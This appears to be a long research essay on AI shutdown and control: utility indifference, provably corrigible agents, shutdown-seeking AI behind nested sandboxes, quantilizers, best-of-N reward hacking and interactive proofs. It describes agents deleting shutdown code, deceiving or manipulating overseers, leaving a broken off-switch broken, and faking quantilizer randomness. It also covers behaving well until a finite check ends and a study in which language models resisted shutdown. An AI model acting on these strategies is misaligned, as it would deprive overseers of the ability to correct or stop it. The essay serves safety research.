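In the example, normal work has the highest payoff, 10, only because interfering takes effort away from it. If the agent could deceive the programmers without losing any work, deceiving them would also score 10. A method of alarming them that was certain to succeed would score 10 too, even if it took effort, because the lost work matters only if nobody presses the button. In both cases Δ is zero, so a flawless agent may interfere.

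An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working. If the wire to the button breaks, the agent still expects 10 points, because carrying on is worth as much to it as shutting down. Repairing the wire would take time from its normal work, which would slightly lower its score, so its best policy is to leave the wire broken. Soares and colleagues think a corrigible agent should tend to repair broken safety equipment, or at least report it.

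Recalculating the compensation as circumstances change makes this worse. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 points and a clean shutdown is worth 4 by itself, so the designers add 6 to make them equal. If the agent deletes its shutdown code, a press of the button might lead to a disaster worth −100. But the compensation would then rise to 110, keeping the total at 10. The agent loses nothing by deleting the code, and will delete it if that saves any effort.

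Designers could instead fix the probability of the shutdown button being pressed in the agent's calculations, say at 25%, so that the agent gains nothing by changing the real probability. But suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Its calculations still give a 75% chance that the button stays unpressed, which now happens only if the asteroid misses, so the commitment appears to raise the chance of a miss from 1% to 75%. A flawless agent would find this plan, though a weak one might never do so.

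Designers could also subtract points when an agent deceives people, blocks the shutdown button or builds agents without one. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of such penalties because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for deception that the penalty's definition leaves out. Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent with no reason to search, since designers who expect the search to fail have still built a system that looks for ways to harm them.

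### Five goals ranked by weight

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, does add rewards and penalties for safety to an ordinary task, but he proves how large they must be. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, an assistant has the same three options as the robot in the off-switch game, and can also send the human messages. Its score is a weighted sum of five goals:

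| Goal | How the assistant scores | Weight in a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works | α₂ = 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 6 |
| Caution | Between 0 and −1, depending on how much its move changes a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply works | α₄ = 5 |
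| Task | The value of the outcome, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must be positive, run from largest to smallest, and satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) × α₅

Here c_min is the mildest penalty the caution goal can give for a side effect. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the weights in the table pass because 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5, and 5 > 4.

Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that under these conditions every optimal policy waits for permission, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and avoids side effects. Within those limits, such a policy does the task as well as possible.

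The proof removes a fault from a policy and compares the guaranteed gain in score with the largest possible loss. For example, replacing "act at once" with "wait" raises the deference score from −1 to +1, which adds 20 points. In the worst case, the change loses 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task. The new policy is still at least 1 point better, so a policy that ever acts without permission can't be the best one. The proof then does the same for lies and side effects.

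| Fault removed | Guaranteed gain | Largest possible loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting at once or switching itself off | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Lying | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Causing a side effect | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Each margin is a positive Δ, which utility indifference could not guarantee. The argument also does not require the assistant to be uncertain or the human to be rational. Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, stopped asking Alice when he was confident enough or she made too many mistakes, but Nayebi's assistant would still ask in both cases.

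In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that couldn't describe its code lowered the payoff by always waiting. Nayebi's assistant can send messages, so it could avoid that loss.

### What the theorem leaves to the game and the human

None of the margins include the switch-access weight, 7. The proof doesn't need it because, under the game's rules, waiting never disables the switch. The rules also ensure that the assistant stops after a refusal. The theorem therefore shows that the assistant will ask, but the designers must make sure that it can't tamper with the switch while it waits or continue after a refusal.

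True messages can also mislead. Once the safety goals are satisfied, the assistant chooses the true message with the highest expected task value, given how the human is likely to respond. If its task goal is slightly wrong, it has a reason to choose the facts most likely to win approval for the wrong action. Nayebi accepts that a true message can leave out crucial information, but relies on the caution goal to prevent irreversible actions that the human has not approved. Selective honesty falls outside the definition of a lie, and this kind of gap made Soares and colleagues distrust penalties.

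Waiting for permission does not guarantee a good result either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but a careless overseer approves everything. The human ends up with −2 even though the assistant follows every rule. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer always refuses when the action's expected value is below that of shutdown, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

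### Flawless planning for a slightly wrong goal

A real assistant would have to learn the five goals from data, and would learn them imperfectly. Theorem 2 bounds the probability that it acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect in a single round:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

where C is the sum of 1 divided by each margin, and ε is the planning error plus four times the model error. Planning error is the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best average score. Model error is the largest gap between the learned score and the true score over every possible course of events.

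In the worked example, C is 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5, or 3.2. If the planning error and the model error are both 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is 16%. If planning is flawless and the model error is unchanged, ε is 0.04 and the bound is still 12.8%.

These figures follow from the theorem, but its definition of planning error is awkward. Nayebi measures planning error against the true score, so by Theorem 1 an assistant with no planning error would never fail, however badly it had learned the goals. But an assistant can only plan for the score it has learned. If planning error is measured against the learned score instead, the same steps give an ε equal to the planning error plus *twice* the model error.

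| Errors | Bound in the paper | Bound with planning measured against the learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.01 | 16% | 9.6% |
| Flawless planning, model error 0.01 | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Planning error 0.01, perfectly learned goals | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| No errors | 0% | 0% |

In both versions, most of the bound comes from the model error. An assistant that executes flawlessly will still pursue a misstated goal. The bounds are upper limits, and the real failure rate could be much lower. But even with flawless planning, the model error would have to be below about 0.0008, on a score that can range from −29 to 17, to bring the paper's bound down to 1%. Multiplying every weight by ten would not help, because it would also multiply errors in the learned goals by ten.

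Milder side effects make the conditions harder to meet. If the mildest penalty were −0.1 instead of −0.5, the caution weight would have to exceed 20, and the three weights above it would also have to rise.

### More than one round

A single round leaves out the main reason to resist shutdown, which is what the agent could do later. Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds, in which the assistant counts each round γ times as much as the one before. It requires every margin to exceed

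2γ / (1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

With the example's weights, the sum in brackets is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.0085. This means the assistant must care less than 1% as much about the next round as about this one. Nayebi suggests that other weights would allow γ up to 0.2 for this c_min, but his calculation raises the caution weight without accounting for the weights that must stay above it. No choice of weights that meets all the conditions allows γ to reach 0.05. For more patient agents, he proposes capping the rewards.

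An agent this impatient has little reason to resist shutdown anyway. The bound also grows quickly when the goals are not exactly right. With γ at 0.005 and both errors at 0.01, it is about 32% for the first round and exceeds 100% by the second, which makes it uninformative. With no errors, it stays at zero for the whole game.

The multi-round version must also meet the requirement about successors, so Nayebi defines the action that creates a new agent so that it copies the five goals exactly. The February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty for changing the assistant's own goals or weights. It also measures side effects against what would have happened had the assistant done nothing for one step, because the world can change on its own.

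*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts an existing goal into one that leads the system to accept shutdown. The paper claims that its method satisfies all the requirements except the one about successors, for which it offers an extension. The method can start from any goal, whereas the off-switch theorem requires a system that is already trying to do what a human wants.

### Checking an agent that someone has modified

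An attacker might overwrite the five goals, so Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check a modified agent. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and takes a forbidden action if and only if the program finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any given agent will ever take a forbidden action could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

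This rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove that a particular agent is safe, as Theorem 1 does for one design. They can also refuse to run any agent for which they have no proof.

Nayebi makes an exception for a limited number of steps, since a checker can simulate the agent for that long. He argues that a randomised test can then give an answer efficiently without revealing private data. His test estimates how often the agent misbehaves across many simulations, adds random noise for privacy, and passes the agent if the result is below 25%. This can distinguish an agent that always misbehaves from one that never does, but it would usually pass an agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs. A checker would need about 300 accurate simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing that agent misbehave even once.

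A longer simulation also doesn't protect against an agent that waits. If a flawless agent with a hostile goal expects the check to cover 10,000 steps, it can behave well until step 10,001.

### Agents whose main goal is to be shut down

Soares and colleagues treated an agent's desire for shutdown as a fault, but other researchers want to use it as a safety device. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) describe this desire as a tripwire. If the AI works out how to escape human control, it shuts itself down instead of harming anyone.

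In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the AI a main goal of being shut down and a second goal of being helpful. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with a shutdown button between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI get out and reach the button. An AI that can't reach the button does best by being helpful.

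For example, the designers could create a public web page that lets the AI out of the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI about the page. If the AI ever gained free access to the web, it could achieve its main goal at once. If it became able to manipulate people, it might do the same by persuading someone to visit the page.

Conitzer offers an informal theorem that developers using this method will never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous combination of abilities there is a lower one for which four things hold:

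- An AI with the lower abilities can break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between the two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- Developers will then immediately stop building stronger AI.

The proof is that if developers ever built a dangerous AI, they would already have tested a weaker one that could reach the button. That AI would have pressed it, and the developers would have stopped before building the dangerous one.

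Suppose an AI's ability is scored from 0 to 100, and it can leave the inner sandbox at 60 and becomes dangerous at 80. Developers who test AIs at 50, 70 and 90 get a warning at 70, while those who go straight from 50 to 90 get no warning.

The argument needs a competent agent, because an AI that could reach the button but overlooks a way to escape gives no warning. An AI trained to complete every task it receives is also a problem, because it may postpone shutdown until it has finished its second goal, and may make major changes to the world in the process. Competence also makes the method more practical, since a good decision-maker would soon see that it can't escape and start doing useful work.

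But people can't use the theorem if they assume that the first AI they switch on is both flawless and dangerous. If that AI starts at 90, nobody tests one at 70. Safety then depends on how the AI chooses to shut itself down.

A flawless agent might do harm to ensure that it is shut down. Conitzer mentions blowing up the world, creating other AIs to make sure the shutdown has worked, and delaying while it prepares backup plans. Suppose people might restart the AI after it presses the button, so pressing it gives a 99.9% chance of staying off for good, and destroying its data centres first raises that chance to 99.99%. If the AI's goal is to stay off for good, its best plan is to destroy them, but if its goal is only to be off within the next minute, it can press the button and has no reason to do more. Conitzer suggests asking for a quick and graceful shutdown, but admits that designers may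 struggle to define this precisely.

Weak agents may also misbehave to get themselves shut down. A customer-service assistant that can't escape any sandbox might still insult customers so that it gets withdrawn. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this incentive to manipulate people is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. One of Conitzer's variants reduces it with a promise to shut the AI down if it does its job reasonably well.

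The assumption that developers will stop depends on their choices, so no amount of skill in the AI can guarantee it. After each shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox a little and try again, until the AI was capable of serious harm but could no longer reach the button.

### Disputes over how hard the problem is

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that researchers have shown shutdown to be a hard problem in the most important case, where an AI is about to cause an existential catastrophe and people ask it to stop. One of his targets is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will cause the button to be pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only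 about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes what the agent believes, because it is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. It may also change what the agent prefers, since an agent that respects people's wishes may prefer to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to.

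The point about evidence has the same limit as the off-switch theorem, since an agent that already knows what a request would reveal learns nothing from it. The point about respect is stronger, but it assumes that the agent values compliance, which is what Nayebi and others are trying to build. Researchers still dispute whether ordinary training would produce that value anyway. Thorstad makes a good case that some pessimistic models of training are implausible. In one result, for instance, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar treat every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. Thorstad objects that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

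*The Veto Variable* argues that even a benevolent goal may not protect the off switch. Suppose an AI adds up the welfare of 8 billion people, and 1,000 of them have the power to stop it. Those 1,000 people count for only one part in 8 million of the total, so the AI loses little by manipulating them, and loses nothing if it can do so without making them worse off. The argument assumes that the AI sees no value in being corrected. Thorstad's agents do, which is partly why the two papers reach different conclusions.

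Thornley's own solution is an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it has no reason to avoid shutdown merely to run longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose between the lengths at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

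Thorstad objects that this training makes the agent perform worse. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent always chooses the long game, while the trained agent averages 50.5 coins. The trained agent also delays the end of the game in half its runs, by design, so an agent's lack of preference for staying on does not guarantee that it will leave the button alone.

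Experiments with language models are also open to dispute. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions.

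*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes such tests less artificial by replaying recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks and inserting a shutdown request at different points. It can use fresh recordings, so the models are less likely to have seen the test during training. If a model resists a clear request, that is evidence that it lacks the goal a shutdown proof assumes. If it complies, it may have that goal or a different one that compliance happened to serve.

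## Quantilizers, which limit how hard a system may search

Proofs about best policies protect people only if the system's goal is almost exactly right. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent good enough at maximising a fixed but flawed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. They also give reason to doubt that designers can specify a safe goal, which would require an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want.

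Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Marklund and his co-authors give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would hardly get a single change accepted, and it would be even less likely to black out a country. They also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce something valuable.

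In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that pursues a possibly flawed goal but has a precise limit on how hard it may search for ways to achieve it.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a stated goal, a fraction q, and a trusted *base distribution*, which gives a probability to every action. The probabilities might reflect how likely a human would be to take each action. The quantilizer then does two things:

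1. It ranks the actions by their expected utility for the stated goal.
2. It goes down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of those actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

A 10% quantilizer therefore takes a random action from the best tenth of what a human might do. If q is 100%, the quantilizer imitates the human. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, though only over actions that the human might take. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. Causing more deaths from some other illness would reduce cancer rates, but people hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it.

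A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how q matters. A language model can give three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed measure scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser always gives answer C, the rarest and worst. Applying Taylor's rule to these numbers gives the following averages:

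| How the system chooses | Average measured score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 100%) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 51% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 5% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Maximiser, or quantilizer with q = 2% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The measured score rises all the way down the table, while the true quality rises and then collapses. A developer who saw only the measured score would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes quantilizers in general for having a parameter that seems to improve performance as one adjusts it further, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

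According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), tighter selection on a measure stays useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the measure's error. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest-scoring actions are mostly those with the largest errors, and selecting harder makes the real result worse.

### The 1/q bound

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If a is below the cut-off, Q(a) is zero. If it is above, Q(a) is γ(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between. So for every action

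Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the cost of any harm that the stated goal leaves out. Costs can't be negative, so multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality. Adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

Suppose a human would take some disastrous action once in a billion choices. A 1% quantilizer takes it at most 100 times as often, which is at most once in ten million choices. Over a million choices, the chance of disaster is at most 10%, compared with 0.1% for the human. A developer who tolerated only a 1% chance would have to stop the system after 100,000 choices. If the disastrous action scores best on the stated goal, a maximiser takes it at every choice.

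The derivation doesn't depend on how well the system ranks the actions. Even if a system with unlimited computing power and every relevant fact ranks them perfectly, the bound is still 100 times the base cost. The bound would hold even if an enemy chose the ranking, as long as the system then drew at random from the top 1% of the base distribution. This is a large advantage over an inability argument, which fails as soon as the system becomes skilled.

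### Why no other rule does better

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost, for every possible cost function. Taylor also proved that, of all the rules for choosing actions that meet this limit, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility for the stated goal.

To see why, suppose q is 1% and some other rule takes one action 500 times as often as the base distribution does. An adversary who knows the rule can put all the cost on that action, which makes the rule 500 times as costly as the base. A rule that satisfies the condition therefore can't take any action more than 100 times as often as the base does. To score as well as possible under that cap, a rule must raise the best action's probability to the cap, then the next best action's, and so on until it has used up all the probability, which makes it a quantilizer.

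The guarantee is therefore a worst case over costs. If C is the set of all non-negative costs that average at most k under the base distribution, then

max over c in C of E_Q[c] ≤ k / q

Here the system's behaviour is fixed, and the maximum is taken over everything that could be wrong with its goal, rather than over everything the system might do, as in the hostile reading. Designers therefore don't need to know what they left out of the goal.

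Relying on a quantilizer does require knowing that ordinary behaviour rarely causes hidden harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the quantilizer's guarantee with that of plain imitation. An imitator loses at most k to hidden costs, and a quantilizer at most k/q, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the stated score by more than k × (1/q − 1). At q = 1%, the gain must exceed 99 times the base's average hidden cost. If people's ordinary actions do hidden damage worth 0.01 points on average, the quantilizer has to gain more than 0.99 points.

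Carey also found that the guarantee can disappear if the goal leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose 1% of a research team's ordinary actions each bring an unmeasured benefit of 990 points and the other 99% each do 10 points of unmeasured damage. The average is zero, so the team's behaviour looks harmless. But a 10% quantilizer whose top tenth happens to exclude the valuable actions loses 10 points every time. If there is no limit on the hidden benefits or harms, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

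### A hostile system is not a quantilizer

The proof assumes that the system draws its action at random. If a system has adopted Taylor's rule and makes no mistakes, it follows the rule exactly and the bound applies. Under the hostile reading, the system might not be a quantilizer, even if its designers intended it to be one, and it can take the action that best serves its own goal.

Observers would struggle to tell a hostile system from a true quantilizer, because a true quantilizer might have drawn any action in the top 1%. The hostile system can pick whichever of those actions suits it and claim to have chosen at random. If it took an action that should occur once in ten million draws, that would be strong evidence against it, but the action would already have done its damage. The theorem therefore protects designers from a flaw in the goal they stated, but not from a system that ended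 up choosing in a different way.

### Experiments, and language models that pick the best of N

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games. In each, he gave the system a flawed score and several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations. In the pinball game, a player can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. In all three games, the maximisers did well on the flawed score but badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score.

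The results were less impressive against plain imitation. A 1% quantilizer did much better than the imitator in a game where a one-legged robot hops forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theorem gave a guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated Taylor's rule.

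GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry on a discussion site, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Papers such as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still cite quantilizers, but most of the recent work concerns a similar method called best-of-N. In best-of-N, a language model produces N answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls it the most widely used method of its type.

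Best-of-N obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The system can return only answers that appear among the N samples, and the chance that a given answer appears is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-100 is therefore as safe, in this sense, as a 1% quantilizer. The optimality theorem implies that it can't score better, and it scores slightly worse, since its choice ranks on average at about the 99th percentile of the base distribution, while the quantilizer's ranks at the 99.5th.

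It also has the same weakness. In the example with three answers, best-of-5 gives an average true quality of 0.84, compared with the model's usual 0.74. With best-of-100, the bad answer appears in 87% of batches and is chosen every time it appears, so the average quality falls to 0.47. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where further selection stops helping. The threshold differs from case to case, and true quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

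Taylor assumed that the stated goal is accurate for typical actions but may be badly wrong for strange ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the same assumption and lowers an answer's score when it is unlike the model's typical answers. Other papers change the selection step. In ordinary best-of-N, drawing more samples also means selecting harder. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) separates sample count from selection strength by adding a second setting, M, that controls how closely the method keeps to the original model. Its performance then never gets worse as N grows. Similarly, a quantilizer can draw a million samples to estimate the top 1% more accurately while keeping q at 1%.

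### Harm in the base distribution

The bound is a multiple of the harm already in the base distribution. If ordinary people would do something disastrous once in 1,000 choices, a 1% quantilizer may do it once in ten, and a 0.1% quantilizer may do it every time. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) reports the same limitation in systems that filter out unsafe answers before choosing the best, because some unsafe answers get through the filter and the selection step may then favour them. A bound can limit how much harm the selection step adds, but it can't remove the harm that got past the filter.

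A base distribution that treats all possibilities as equally likely would be a poor choice. The results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) apply to quantilizers that draw from such a distribution over outcomes. If 90% of the possible outcomes require an agent to stay switched on, resisting shutdown has 90% of the base probability. Human behaviour is a better starting point because people rarely do most of the things that are physically possible.

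But designers only have a model of human behaviour, which may be wrong about rare actions. Suppose people would take the disastrous action once in a billion choices, but the model's estimate is once in 100,000. The true bound for a 1% quantilizer is then one in 1,000, not one in ten million. Sampling is unlikely to expose the error in advance, since it would take about 3 billion harmless samples to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. I see no way around this without an independent reason to trust the model, and *Embedded Agency* likewise asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

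### Repeated choices

The figure of 10% for a million choices rests on the assumption that each action causes harm on its own. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where individually harmless actions can cause harm in combination.

Suppose a system types a six-digit code into a lock, one digit at a time, and the base distribution makes every digit equally likely. A random code has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock. If the system has the correct code and the goal of opening the lock, and applies a 10% quantilizer to each digit, the top tenth contains only the correct digit, so it types the right code every time. The quantilizer makes no single digit more than ten times as likely, but over six digits it makes the correct code a million times as likely.

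If the system instead applies the 10% quantilizer once, to whole codes, its chance of opening the lock is at most 1 in 100,000. Designers can restore the bound by quantilizing over complete plans. This makes the system less useful, because the limit on how selective it can be now covers all its actions together instead of each one separately.

Vanessa Kosoy offered a compromise in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018). An MDP (Markov decision process) is a standard model of sequential decisions, in which each action moves the system from one state to another. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost adds up from step to step. Under this assumption, her algorithm finds the best policy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising. The assumption would fail for the lock if the model's states did not record which digits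 the system had already typed.

### Building other agents

A system that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the job, since that would certainly meet the standard. MIRI replies that this objection is weaker against a quantilizer, because handing a task to an unrestricted maximiser is itself an action, and the cap on an action's probability applies to it. If people would hand over the task once in a billion choices, a 1% quantilizer would do so at most once in ten million.

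The reply depends on people rarely doing such a thing. Among professional software engineers who build AI agents, starting an agent that pursues a score may be one action in 50, and a 1% quantilizer that imitates them could do it every time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor. Designers would have to keep those actions out of the base distribution or make them very rare in it.

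### The objection about bits

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimiser with a short output. The output is log₂(1/q) bits long, or about 6.6 bits for a 1% quantilizer. They reason that if restricting an AI's output is not enough to make it safe, quantilizing isn't either.

The first half of the argument starts from a numbered list of 100 actions drawn from the base distribution. On average, one of them is in the top 1%. An optimiser limited to naming a number from 1 to 100, which takes 6.6 bits, can pick that action and do about as well as the quantilizer. The second half starts from a plan that takes 30 bits to describe. If the base distribution gives every 30-bit description a chance of about one in a billion, a quantilizer with q set to one in a billion will find that plan or one that scores at least as well.

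The second half requires a base distribution that favours whatever is short to describe, which a distribution of human behaviour doesn't do. "Build a machine that maximises the score whatever the consequences" is a short description of something people almost never do, so its base probability can be far lower than its length alone would lead us to expect. The critics are right about very small values of q, though. If q is one in a billion, the bound on the one-in-a-billion disaster is 100%, which is no protection.

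The comparison also suggests a way to use the bound against a hostile system. Suppose a weaker model that people trust draws 100 possible actions, and the powerful system may only pick one by replying with a number from 1 to 100. If each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of being disastrous, the chance that the list contains any disaster is at most one in ten million, so the risk per choice is no higher than that, whatever the powerful system wants and however well it chooses. This is a control argument, and it depends on the trusted model and on the powerful system having no other way to act.

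The system gains more freedom as it makes more choices. Twenty choices carry about 133 bits, enough to encode a 16-character message, so the designers would also have to limit what the system could achieve through a series of actions that each look ordinary.

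## Interactive proofs and debate, which check a prover of any ability

A quantilizer's bound holds only if the system really chooses at random. Computer scientists have other guarantees that hold however the system chooses and however much computing power it has, because they depend on how a weaker party checks the system's claims. These guarantees limit what the system can get the checker to believe, but they don't directly limit what the system does.

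In an *interactive proof*, a powerful, untrusted *prover* exchanges messages with a weak *verifier* to convince it that a claim is true. The proof must be *complete*, meaning that a prover can get a true claim accepted, and *sound*, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does. *Lecture 6* (de Castro, 2017), notes from an MIT course on randomness, requires the verifier to be right only two times out of three in each case, because repeating the exchange can make errors as rare as needed.

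### Two graphs and a secret coin

A graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder. The obvious way is to try every renumbering, and a graph with 50 points has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them.

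Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity*, showed that a prover can convince a weak verifier without going through that list. In its simplest form, one round of the protocol goes as follows:

1. The verifier flips a coin in secret to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier picked.
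4. If the prover is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise it starts another round with a new coin flip and a new renumbering.

Suppose one graph is a star, with a central point joined to three others, and the other is a chain of four points. The star has a point with three lines no matter how the verifier renumbers it, and the chain has no such point, so the prover always answers correctly.

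Now suppose the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic. Every renumbered graph that the prover might receive is then equally likely to have come from either original. Let r be the chance that the prover answers "the first graph". Since the coin has no effect on what the prover sees, r is the same whichever graph the verifier picked, and

P(the prover is right) = ½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½

The r cancels, so the result holds for every strategy. The chance that a false claim gets through 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This bound has the same form as the one for the hostile reading: it takes the maximum over all provers, including those that can finish any calculation. More computing power doesn't help the prover because the message contains no information about the coin.

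### What the guarantee rests on

If the prover is told how the coin landed, it can repeat the answer back and pass every round with a false claim, using hardly any computation. The protocol therefore works against a prover with unlimited computation but not against one with full knowledge.

If the prover can partly predict the coin, the test gives less protection. If the coin comes up heads 60% of the time and the prover knows this, it can always guess heads. It then gets a false claim through 20 rounds about once in 27,000 attempts instead of once in a million, and the verifier needs 28 rounds to restore the original protection.

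The guarantee against a prover with unlimited computation also requires the coin flips to come from physical randomness, or from something else that no calculation can reproduce. Ordinary programs produce "random" numbers by stretching a short seed with a fixed formula. If the seed is 128 bits long, such a prover can try every seed and see which one would have produced the graph it received. Graphs with 50 points usually have so many different renumberings that only one seed fits, and the prover can then predict every later coin flip.

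Other interactive proofs let the prover see the verifier's coin flips. De Castro's notes report a theorem by Goldwasser and Sipser that these proofs can check just as many kinds of claim as proofs that hide the flips. For two graphs without symmetries, each with n points, the method uses the collection of all graphs made by renumbering the points of either one. The collection has n! members if the two graphs are isomorphic and twice as many if they are not. The verifier announces a randomly chosen rule that assigns a code number to every graph, then asks the prover for a member of the collection whose code is zero.

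Suppose there are four times as many codes as members of the smaller collection. With a suitable family of rules, a member with code zero exists at most 25% of the time if the graphs are isomorphic, and at least 37.5% of the time if they are not. The verifier can repeat the request until it can tell the two rates apart. The prover sees the rule, but it can't produce a member with code zero when none exists.

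### The one-time pad and RSA

Codes show the same difference between knowing a secret and being able to compute it. A one-time pad combines a message with a random secret key of the same length, which the sender uses only once. Even with unlimited computation, someone who intercepts five coded letters and tries every key will get every possible five-letter message, with no way to tell which one was sent.

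In RSA, a widely used public-key system, each user publishes a number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages sent to that user. No known method finds the primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but a computer with unlimited power could try every possible divisor.

| What the opponent has | One-time pad | RSA | Graph protocol |
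|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary computer | Holds | Believed to hold | Holds |
| Unlimited computation | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| The secret itself | Fails | Fails | Fails |

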